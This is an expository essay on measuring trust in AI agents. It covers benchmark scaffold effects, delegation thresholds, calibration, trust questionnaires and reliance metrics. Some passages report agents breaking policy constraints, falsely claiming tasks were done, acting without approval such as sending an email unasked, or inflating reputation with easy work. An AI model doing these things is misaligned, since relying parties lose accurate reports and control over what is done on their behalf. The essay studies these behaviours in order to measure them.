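# Trust Measurement for AI Agents: How Trust Is Quantified and Whether Trust Scores Predict Reliable Behaviour

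## What a trust score for an AI agent claims

A trust score for an AI agent is a number, or a short set of numbers, that someone can use to judge how far to depend on the agent. An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and instructions it uses to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program or answering a customer and then issuing the refund. The relying party is the person, company or other agent that decides whether to hand over such a task. It usually cannot watch every step, so it bases its decision on the agent's record or a summary of it.

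Trust scores for AI agents come from four sources. Questionnaires record how capable, honest or dependable people think an agent is. Outcome records count how often the agent's past tasks succeeded and failed. Repeated tests run the agent on the same tasks several times and measure how often it gets the same result. Ratings collect the judgements of users or other agents that have dealt with it. These sources measure different things, such as opinion in a questionnaire and behaviour in a repeated test, but people use all the resulting scores to predict what the agent will do next.

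### Whose record it is

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), turns that text into actions, supplies tools and memory, and decides when to stop. The same model can behave differently in another scaffold.

Studies disagree about how much the scaffold changes a model's results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined public results from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which coding agents try to resolve 500 real issues from software projects. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 168 issues in one scaffold and 317 in another. This was not an experiment, though, and the stronger teams may simply have put in more work. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The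 Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared scaffolds on the same tasks and found gaps of only 0 to 8 points in pass rate, but differences of up to fortyfold in the amount of text the model processed per solved task. The effect may also shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a spread of 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 4 for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 taken together.

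An AI agent's score can still depend on the harness used to test it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark of unfamiliar environments with a harness that let it carry forward notes it chose, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

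A relying party needs to know whether a ranking of agents compares models or whole configurations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated a reliability coefficient for both kinds of ranking. The coefficient is the variance from lasting differences between the things ranked, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance from measurement error that can change their order. A value of 1 means a perfectly stable ranking. Depending on the benchmark, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone. A score for a bare model name is therefore much weaker evidence than a score for a whole configuration of model, scaffold, tools and instructions. A configuration's score also needs a date, since Liu and colleagues found three submissions with the same model and nominally the same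 scaffold that resolved 198, 277 and 314 issues.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and reputation

Trust belongs to the relying party. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control it. So there has to be something to lose. And trust is the willingness to take a risk, which comes before actually taking it. It also differs from predictability. Their example is a boss who always "shoots the messenger": everyone knows what he will do, and for that very reason nobody brings him bad news. An agent that reliably deletes the wrong file is predictable in just this way. (The later literature on the components of trust builds largely on the same article.)

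An agent's trustworthiness is its actual tendency to do what others rely on it to do, whatever anyone believes. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) adds a distinction from philosophy that applies directly to trust scores. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when it matches what the trusted party can really do. Someone who relies on a forged performance report may have justified trust that is not well-grounded, while someone who guesses right has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

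Reliance is what the relying party does, such as delegating a task or skipping a check. Baltes and colleagues object to studies that measure trust by how often programmers accept generated code, because time pressure can also raise acceptance and many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Software can also be the relying party. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), the four most capable of the six models tested checked a reliable teammate's work about 60 to 85% less than that of a teammate with no history.

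Some philosophers doubt that "trust" applies to AI agents, because a program cannot betray anyone. Mayer and colleagues' definition also covers only parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition. The objection matters little for trust scores, because they have to forecast an agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent is capable of betrayal.

Reputation, finally, is the shared record of an agent's past behaviour, open to parties that have never dealt with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes this public history from trust, which it describes as a private threshold that each delegator sets according to context. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. The same passage also defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief in the agent. This is slightly confusing, because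 belief and threshold are different quantities and a delegator needs both to decide whether to delegate.

### The delegation threshold

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman analysed placing trust as a bet. In one of his cases, a Norwegian shipowner calls a London banker on a Friday afternoon. He needs £200,000 within half an hour, or an Amsterdam shipyard will hold his ship over the weekend. The banker arranges the money without a contract. The banker knows what he could lose and has a rougher idea of the future business he could gain, but the main unknown is the chance of repayment.

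The same three quantities settle whether to delegate a task to an agent. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds, B the gain from success and L the loss from failure, and let not delegating be worth 0. The expected value of delegating is

pB − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when pB > (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: delegate when

p > L / (B + L)

Coleman wrote the rule in an equivalent form, as odds: p/(1 − p) > L/B. If the shipowner's future business had been worth £10,000 to the bank (an invented figure), the banker would have needed to be about 95% sure of him.

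For a task with B = 1 and L = 19, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. For a second task with B = 1 and L = 3, it is 0.75. If an agent's true success rate on both tasks is 0.90, the relying party loses an average of 1.0 each time the agent attempts the first task and gains an average of 0.6 each time it attempts the second. The same score therefore rules out delegating the first task and justifies delegating the second.

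Much practical advice about delegation amounts to changing L. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) considers what evidence a single software patch needs. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it can catch a mistake, but if the agent commits it unreviewed, a subtle fault may surface only in production. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

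The rule assumes a relying party that is neutral about risk. It also assumes that the alternative is worth nothing, which is often false. If doing the job by hand is worth V, the threshold rises to (L + V)/(B + L), so in the first example a V of 0.5 moves it from 0.95 to 0.975. A fixed cutoff for a "trusted" badge therefore builds in particular gains and losses, which may differ from the reader's.

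### Competence and conduct

The arithmetic so far covers only one kind of failure. Agents can fail in competence, when they are unable to do the task, or in conduct, when they overstep instructions and permissions or misreport what they did. *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, separates the two with two averages. For each task, let G be 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let V be 1 if it breaks a constraint on the way and 0 if it doesn't. The task success rate is the average of G, and the success rate under constraint is the average of G × (1 − V). The difference between them is the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a constraint.

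That gap can be large. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites results from a web benchmark on which agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% within policy. The low completion rate suggests that these were fairly early agents. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 71 of 570 successful runs (12%) on one benchmark contained a violation, while 95 to 99% of successful runs on an airline customer-service test had none. Much of this difference comes from the grading, because the airline test compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change often fails the task as well.

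Good conduct without competence is common too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested sixteen models on 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, for a total of 2,640 trials. The agent respected every prohibition in 2,408 trials (91.2%), but 644 of those still failed, leaving 1,764 full successes. The other 232 trials had a breach. An agent that did nothing would presumably break no prohibitions. If failures without a breach do no harm, delegating these tasks is worthwhile only if the harm from a breach is less than about 7.6 times the benefit of a success (1,764/232). This threshold can't be calculated from the overall success rate of 67% alone. The figures pool all sixteen models, so they illustrate the method and do not describe any one agent.

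False reports make matters worse, because the relying party does not know there is anything to repair. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 tasks and confirmed false claims of completion by every model. Some developers have begun to publish separate figures for completion and conduct. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports that its authors' company's assistant completed 71% of errands and did nothing the user had not agreed to in 94% of runs that contained a trap. Completion and conduct are the right two figures to ask for, although a vendor's test of its own product needs independent confirmation.

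### How to test the forecast

If a trust score is a probability, anyone can check it as they would a weather forecast, by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the agent succeeds. The score is calibrated if the two match, so that the agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks given 80%. A calibrated score may still fail to distinguish the tasks an agent is likely to complete from those it is likely to fail.

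Suppose an agent attempts 50 routine tasks and 50 hard ones, and succeeds on 48 of the routine tasks and 32 of the hard ones. A score of 0.80 for every task is perfectly calibrated, because the agent succeeds on 80 of the 100 tasks. But the score is useless for deciding which tasks to hand over, because it is the same for routine and hard tasks.

The flat score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The flat score ties every pair, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. A split score would instead give the routine tasks 0.96 and the hard ones 0.64. The 80 successes and 20 failures form 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, of which the split score orders 864 correctly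 and 64 wrongly and ties 672, for an AUC of 0.75.

The Brier score measures both properties together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The table also includes an overconfident score and shows the net gain, with B = 1, to a relying party that follows each score.

| Score | Routine | Hard | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier | Net gain, L = 3 | Net gain, L = 19 |
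|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes | 0.50 | 0.160 | 20 | 0 |
| Split | 0.96 | 0.64 | yes | 0.75 | 0.134 | 42 | 10 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.90 | no | 0.75 | 0.169 | 20 | 10 |

With L = 3, using the flat score means giving the agent the hard tasks along with the rest, and on the hard tasks 18 failures outweigh 32 successes. The overconfident score leads to the same mistake, even though it ranks the tasks exactly as the split score does. Its Brier score is also worse than the flat score's.

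The flat score is also the baseline that any serious score has to beat, and some do not. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), several automatic evaluators judged whether customer-service agents had complied with policy. Their weighted agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while calling every run compliant achieved 0.688. The human annotators agreed with one another only 65 to 74% of the time, so the labels are part of the problem, and conduct may be harder to grade than competence.

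A trust score that beats a baseline on old data still has to be tested on held-out tasks, which are kept out of the data used to build the score, to show how well it predicts new outcomes. Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench results that correctly classified 86.8% of individual outcomes, against a base rate of 55.0%. They measured this accuracy on the same outcomes they had used to fit the model, so it shows that the model describes those outcomes well but not how well it would predict new ones.

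How much the held-out tasks differ from the tasks used to produce a score matters a good deal. Hardy and colleagues held out four entire benchmarks and tested whether their estimates of model ability tracked performance there better than average accuracy did. This is a harder test than holding out a few tasks from each benchmark, but they do not offer it as evidence of validity in every deployment. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work, and held-out tasks drawn from that same work would not reveal the inflation.

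## Dimensions of trust taken from research on people and automation

Psychologists divided trust into dimensions long before AI agents existed. Dimensions are separate grounds for trusting someone, such as skill or honesty. Those used in today's questionnaires about AI come mostly from research on couples, workplaces and industrial automation. Each dimension needs its own kind of evidence, so a trust score based only on a count of completed tasks covers only some of them.

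### Where the dimensions come from

In 1985 John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust changes as a close relationship matures. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, summarises the 1985 account as a sequence. Predictability comes first, as each partner learns to anticipate what the other will do. Dependability, which Lee and See explain as consistency of behaviour, comes second. Faith, a general judgement that one can rely on the other person, comes last.

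Bonnie Muir applied these ideas to machines from 1987 onwards. In her questionnaire, people rate from 1 to 10 how well they can predict a system's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, and how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations. Faith between partners concerns motives, and Lee and See liken it to benevolence, but Muir's item concerns whether a machine will work in new conditions, which is closer to competence.

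Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and named three grounds for it in organisations. Ability means the skills that let someone get results in a particular area. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is goodwill towards the truster. A skilled accountant may still embezzle, so a high score for one quality cannot make up for a low score for another.

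In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed performance, process and purpose as dimensions of trust in automation, and Lee and See built their review around them. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. The table shows roughly how Lee and See line up the three schemes, with a question about an AI agent for each row in the last column.

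| Close relationships | Organisations | Automation | Question about an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Ability | Performance | Does it get the task done, time after time? |
| Dependability | Integrity | Process | Does it use acceptable means and report truthfully? |
| Faith | Benevolence | Purpose | Whose interests does it serve when no instruction applies? |

The terms in each row correspond only loosely. Lee and See count predictability as part of performance, yet when they sort the dimensions used in earlier studies, they put one author's "predictability" under process. Integrity and process also differ once a machine can exceed its permissions. For example, an agent may choose a sensible method for finding a document but open files it had no permission to read along the way.

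### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See also used three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits the machine. One is calibration, the match between the level of trust and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities, called overtrust, leads to misuse. Their example is an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control before the plane crashed. Trust that falls short leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

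Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. High functional specificity means that a person trusts particular functions of a system to different degrees. High temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen, for example when the situation changes.

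This "calibration" differs from the statistical kind, which compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, trace the psychological idea to Muir and describe calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches a system's objective capabilities. But trust ratings and capabilities have no common unit, so a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a forecast that the agent will succeed 80% of the time. To test trust as a forecast, a researcher would have to ask for probabilities instead of ratings, or use one set of tasks to estimate the success rate each rating corresponds to and then check those rates on another set.

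A person can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. The agent in the earlier example succeeded on 96% of routine tasks and 64% of hard ones. A user who expects 80% success on every task is calibrated in the statistical sense, as the flat score is. In Lee and See's terms, the same user distrusts the agent on routine tasks and overtrusts it on hard ones, because the user's trust has low functional specificity.

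Resolution resembles discrimination, but it depends on the size of differences as well as their order. If users give 3.9 to an agent that succeeds half the time and 4.0 to one that succeeds 95% of the time, they have ranked the agents correctly, but their trust has very poor resolution. A reader of the ratings would probably treat the agents as equals.

### From dimensions to numbers

Researchers score different trust questionnaires in much the same way. People rate a list of statements or words, and the researchers reverse the ratings of negative items, then average the ratings across the whole list or within each dimension.

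The best-known example is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its twelve statements are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity", and five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Users rate each statement, usually from 1 to 7, and the score is the average after each negative item's rating is subtracted from 8. If a user gives each positive item a 5 and each negative item a 2, the 2s become 6s and the score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 6)/12, or about 5.4.

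That average doesn't show how a user rated each dimension. A user who rates dependability 7 and integrity 3 gets the same average as one who rates them 3 and 7, although the first should worry about the agent's conduct and the second about its competence. One item, "I am familiar with the system", measures the user's experience, so the score can rise with practice even if the user's opinion of the agent stays the same.

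Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, keeps its parts separate. Its 25 items cover five constructs:

- Perceived understandability: the user can form a mental model of the system and predict what it will do.
- Perceived technical competence: the system performs its tasks accurately, given the information it receives.
- Perceived reliability: the system functions consistently. A sample item is "The system performs reliably".
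- Faith: the user believes that the system will perform even in situations where nobody has tried it.
- Personal attachment: the user likes the system and prefers to use it.

Madsen and Gregor treated understandability, competence and reliability as beliefs, and faith and attachment as feelings. Faith fits awkwardly as a feeling because it is also a prediction of how the system will perform on untried tasks, which is what someone relying on it most wants to know.

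The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, uses words and short phrases instead of full statements. In the sixteen-item version, "reliable", "predictable", "consistent" and "someone you can count on" make up one subscale, and "capable", "skilled", "competent" and "meticulous" make up another. Together these subscales measure performance trust. Moral trust also has two subscales, sincerity (such as "candid" and "genuine") and ethics (such as "principled" and "has integrity"). Each subscale can have its own average, so an agent could score 6 for capability and 2 for sincerity. Of the three questionnaires, this one comes closest to measuring competence and conduct separately.

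### How valid the questionnaires are

A questionnaire has to pass several tests before its scores are meaningful. *Human and AI Trust* (2025), which presents a questionnaire on medical AI for people without expert knowledge, describes six stages: developing the items, evaluating them, running a survey, and testing dimensionality, reliability and validity. Dimensionality is whether the items group into the intended parts, reliability is whether the answers are consistent, and validity is whether they measure what they are supposed to measure.

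*Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review on the human-robot interaction site HRI Scale Database, criticises how the well-known Jian trust scale was developed. Jian and colleagues tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements or whether they had tested the statements. People may well respond differently to the word "integrity" than to "The system has integrity" as a claim about a machine. The reviewers also found no test of validity in the original paper and called its factor analysis non-standard.

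Later work partly filled the gap, 25 years after the scale came out and after many researchers had used it. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, ran two studies across a range of AI applications and concluded that the twelve statements are a valid and reliable measure of human trust in AI.

Malle and Ullman's measure met 8 of the 13 criteria in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). They reported a test of its factor structure and a reliability figure, but no test of validity. Their definition of trust includes benevolence, but the sixteen-item version has no subscale for it. The database recommends a newer version. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to Madsen and Gregor's scale, notes that nobody has yet reported a full validation of the scale. It adds that the affective parts are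 the strongest indicators of trust. If so, a high total may depend heavily on how much people like a system.

Even a fully validated questionnaire measures the attitude of the person who fills it in, and some of that attitude has nothing to do with the agent. People differ in their general propensity to trust, and Lee and See report that pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it more than students did. Two companies could therefore get different scores for the same agent by surveying different staff.

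People who trust automation more are not necessarily less careful in monitoring it. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected only 18.7%. The result shows that inferring behaviour directly from an attitude scale can be badly wrong. It does not show that trust in a particular system makes people vigilant, because the scale measures a general tendency.

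An agent's appearance can also affect trust ratings. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of how human-likeness and eeriness affect trust. Most used subjective measures and relied on static images or hypothetical scenarios, with little live interaction. The review also describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but their actual trust in its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have mistaken the effect of the agent's appearance for an improvement in the agent.

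### What evidence could support each dimension

Scoring the agent itself, rather than its users' feelings about it, requires evidence for each dimension from what the agent does. Ability is the easiest to find evidence for, because counts of successes and failures bear on it directly, as long as the tasks resemble the ones the relying party has in mind. Predictability requires repeated runs, because one success on a task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again.

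To judge an agent's integrity, the relying party needs to know what the agent had permission to do, what it did, and what it claimed to have done. Logs kept by the surrounding software are better evidence than the agent's summary, which may be false. But even a complete log is not enough by itself, because integrity means keeping to principles that the relying party accepts, and different parties accept different principles.

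*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a user considering a monitor and cable that cost £160 together. One version of the user wants to approve even a saved purchase plan, another allows the plan but wants to approve the purchase, and a third lets the agent buy. If the agent places the order without asking, the log is identical in all three cases, but only the third user had allowed the purchase. Anyone reporting an integrity score therefore has to state which permissions it assumes.

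A test of whether an agent follows rules must also include situations where the agent could have broken one. For example, ten thousand searches of a folder that contains nothing private provide no evidence that an agent respects privacy.

Process is harder to assess for an AI agent than for the machines Lee and See had in mind. An engineer can study the algorithm of an industrial controller, but a language model has no comparable set of rules to read. People instead judge it by how far the agent had to go beyond its sources. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) studied an agent that drafts software architecture documents at a large company. The drafts scored 100% for completeness and 93% for consistency. Yet the thirteen practitioners interviewed trusted the agent only conditionally, depending on how much it had to infer beyond the repository and how many reliable drafts they had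 already seen. Eleven rejected agent output that no human had reviewed.

The practitioners' caution was reasonable, since a complete and consistent document can still describe an unsound design. Klatt and colleagues make the same point about their own scoring. (Klatt also built the workflow while working at the company, so the high document scores deserve some caution too.)

Purpose, or benevolence, is the hardest to infer from results. Suppose a shopping agent was built either to serve the buyer or to earn commission for its operator, and that either version finds a suitable computer monitor 95% of the time. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95 = 1, so even a thousand successes would not change the odds that the agent was built to serve the buyer.

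Only cases in which the buyer's interests conflict with the operator's can help show which of them the agent serves. If, to use invented figures, an agent that serves the buyer recommends the cheaper of two equally good monitors in 90% of such cases, and one that favours commission does so in 30%, each recommendation of the cheaper monitor triples the odds that the agent serves the buyer. Real conflicts of interest are seldom so easy to recognise, and an ordinary record of completed tasks may contain very few of them.

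### Should anyone rate software for benevolence?

One argument against applying the concept of trust to AI is that trust involves benevolence, or goodwill, which software may not have. Another is that a program cannot betray anyone. Scholars whom Baltes and colleagues cite add that AI systems have no emotional states and that nobody can hold them responsible. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and warned that companies would use the phrase for ethics washing.

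Ratings of benevolence also have a practical problem, because a developer could probably raise them by changing the agent's tone. People respond to computers socially, and Lee and See cite research in which dominant users tended to accept software that said "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Benevolence ratings would probably reflect this sort of match between the user's personality and the software's manner.

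However, Baltes and colleagues cite philosophers who have adapted theories of trust to AI. Lee and See's concept of purpose also doesn't require the machine to have feelings, because it refers to what the designers intended. If a relying party could learn an agent's purpose, it would have some reason to expect a particular choice in a situation that no record covers. Lee and See draw on Rempel and colleagues to argue that trust based on motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance.

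The best way to judge an agent's benevolence is probably to examine the companies behind it. Baltes and colleagues describe a growing body of work which holds that people can see a system as benevolent only if regulation, audits and established standards govern how engineers build it. A relying party can ask who pays for the agent, what instructions the operator has given it and whether an outsider has checked. This evidence also has limits. Developers' documents are evidence of what they intended, but training a language model can produce tendencies they did not intend, and the evidence for those is the agent's behaviour. The answers should be reported beside a trust score, as a separate finding about the developer and operator, because averaging them into a success rate would obscure both.

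### Model judges as raters of trust

Researchers have begun to have other AI models fill in the questionnaires. Oh and colleagues did this in Proactivity-Gym, a test of agents that offer help before anyone asks for it. The test has ten scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days, with three versions of the user in each. The researchers ran each of 23 combinations of model and scaffold 90 times. Two judge models read the history of each interaction and rated the agent from 1 to 5 on Madsen and Gregor's five constructs. The trust score is the average over judges and constructs.

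A separate measure, depth agreement, is the share of tasks on which the agent went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing material, suggesting an action or carrying it out. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold received the highest trust score, 4.35 out of 5, with 4.79 for understandability and 4.78 for competence but only 3.65 for attachment. It went as far as the user wanted on just 54% of tasks.

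Over all runs, the judges' trust scores correlated at 0.70 with task capability and 0.23 with depth agreement, which when squared means they shared about 49% and 5% of their variance with these measures. So the judges seem to have rated mostly how good the work was, even though the five constructs are meant to cover more than that. Oh and colleagues state that the ratings estimate perceived interaction quality and do not directly measure human psychological trust.

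The two judges' trust scores for the same runs had a correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the scores are consistent but much weaker evidence that they are valid, because both judges are language models and may both tend to reward competent work.

Low depth agreement does not necessarily indicate misconduct, however. Asking too often lowers an agent's score on this measure, as does acting without permission, but only acting without permission is an integrity problem. When the user wanted the agent to go ahead and act, the agents made no valid attempt in 77% of cases.

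Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people, mostly students, to read simulated interaction logs in which the agent's work was always correct. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points out of 5 when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes about approval to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 after the opposite change. In one sequence the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again. Average trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the agent's last action at 4.71.

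The agent suffered these losses even though its work was correct. The people's ratings are hard to compare directly with those of the judge models, because the people read short logs written to isolate this one fault, while the judges read long runs in which the quality of the work varied widely. The people also gave a single overall rating, with the five constructs only as guidance.

### One agent, five levels of trust

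People who use an agent themselves also judge its work separately from its conduct. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several separate questions.

| Task | Perceived success | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
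|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

To test whether trust differed by task, Pochampally and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks each student's five ratings and compares the tasks' average ranks. Chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those they found (chi-squared = 16.08, 4 degrees of freedom, p = .003), but the effect was modest. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 when the students' rankings have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical, was 0.20 for trust and 0.44 for the wish to be asked first.

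The email task had the lowest trust rating, which was significantly below those for the file search, the internship comparison and the submission check in follow-up comparisons. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the message without asking. Pochampally and colleagues relate this to Mayer and colleagues' scheme, treating output quality as a matter of ability and respect for the limits of authorisation as a matter of integrity. They call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted at all, even though it did the job well.

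It is plausible but unproven that the drop in trust reflects doubts about the agent's integrity. The email task also had the lowest perceived success, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so part of the drop may reflect doubts about ability. The evidence is also limited because every student did the tasks in the same order and the researchers wrote the single-item scales for this study. The agent may not have broken any rule, since the task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review. A log of permissions would have shown no violation in that case, even though the student's rating reflected a limit that nobody had written down.

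The students' trust varied by task, which Lee and See call functional specificity. A single rating for the whole agent would not have shown this. The average of the five trust ratings, 3.72, is lower than the students' trust on four of the tasks and well above their trust on the email, the only task where the agent's mistake would have reached someone else.

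## Measuring trust by how people and agents act on a track record

Many researchers measure trust by what people or agents do when a mistake by the agent they rely on would cause harm, and especially by which checks they skip. They look at behaviour because respondents risk nothing by praising an agent in a questionnaire, so someone can rate it as fully dependable and still read every line it writes.

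Skipping a check is a wager that the work is sound. Let c be the cost of checking, L the loss if an error gets through, and p the relying party's estimate of the chance that the work is right. If a check would catch any error, skipping it saves c and loses (1 − p)L on average. Skipping therefore makes sense when (1 − p)L < c, which rearranges to

p > 1 − c/L

With c = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 0.95. A user who knows these values and still doesn't check is acting as if the agent were right more than 95% of the time, whatever level of trust the user reports.

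However, wagers can reflect more than expectations. In the trust game, a standard economics experiment, a player starts with $10 and sends some of it to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner chooses how much to return. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had copies of a language model play this game after training them on documents that portrayed users of AI assistants as either helpful to others or exploitative. When the record showed that an AI user had repaid generously in ten earlier exchanges, both kinds of model expected about $15 back from sending the full $10. Yet the models trained on helpful portrayals sent about $8.60, while those trained on exploitative portrayals sent only $3.70. Generosity may explain part of the difference, since the models trained on helpful portrayals also gave AI users more on average when no repayment was possible.

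### Delegating, accepting and checking

The delegation rate is the share of suitable tasks that someone hands to an agent, and the checking rate is the share of the agent's work that they inspect. Some coding agents ask for permission before each action, so their developers also track the automatic approval rate, the share of sessions in which the user lets the agent proceed without asking.

When an AI only gives advice, researchers count how often people accept it, but the overall acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose an assistant advises on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. One user accepts 80% of the right advice (64 cases) and 80% of the wrong advice (16 cases). Another accepts 90% of the right advice (72 cases) and 20% of the wrong advice (4 cases). Their overall acceptance rates are close, at 80% and 76%, but only the second user can tell good advice from bad.

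People over-rely on an AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people can avoid both. Most asked participants to decide in more than one step, typically before and after seeing the advice. Without the earlier answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant followed the AI or already agreed with it. Of the 22 experiments, 20 studied novices.

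Researchers also use different formulas for reliance. As *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains, some define it by the accuracy of the final decision, and others by the ratio of wrong advice followed to wrong advice not followed. The first user above followed 16 pieces of wrong advice and ignored 4. That user's ratio is 4, but the share of wrong advice followed is 0.80, so readers need to know which formula each study used before comparing them.

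### How closely stated trust follows reliance

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) had users report their trust in an AI assistant after each interaction and compared the latest report with what they did next. Depending on the task, trust correlated with accepting the AI's help at 0.80 to 0.95, with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78, and with under-reliance at −0.90 to −0.74.

These correlations describe group averages, so they look stronger than they would across individual decisions. The researchers pooled all users' interactions, sorted them by trust level and correlated trust with the average behaviour at each level. Averaging removes most of the variation between one decision and the next. Suppose users made equal numbers of decisions at each of eleven trust levels, and acceptance rose steadily from 40% at the lowest level to 60% at the highest. The correlation would be 1.0 across the eleven averages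 but only about 0.13 across individual decisions. Knowing a user's trust level would then hardly help predict that user's next decision.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which users who trust an AI more accept more of its output, whether right or wrong. Raising trust would then lead them to reject less correct output but accept more errors. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may, for example, trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. Among the experiments they reviewed that tried to improve people's judgement, seven reported more appropriate reliance, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

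### How approval changes with experience

Developers can observe reliance on a far larger scale than laboratory researchers can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

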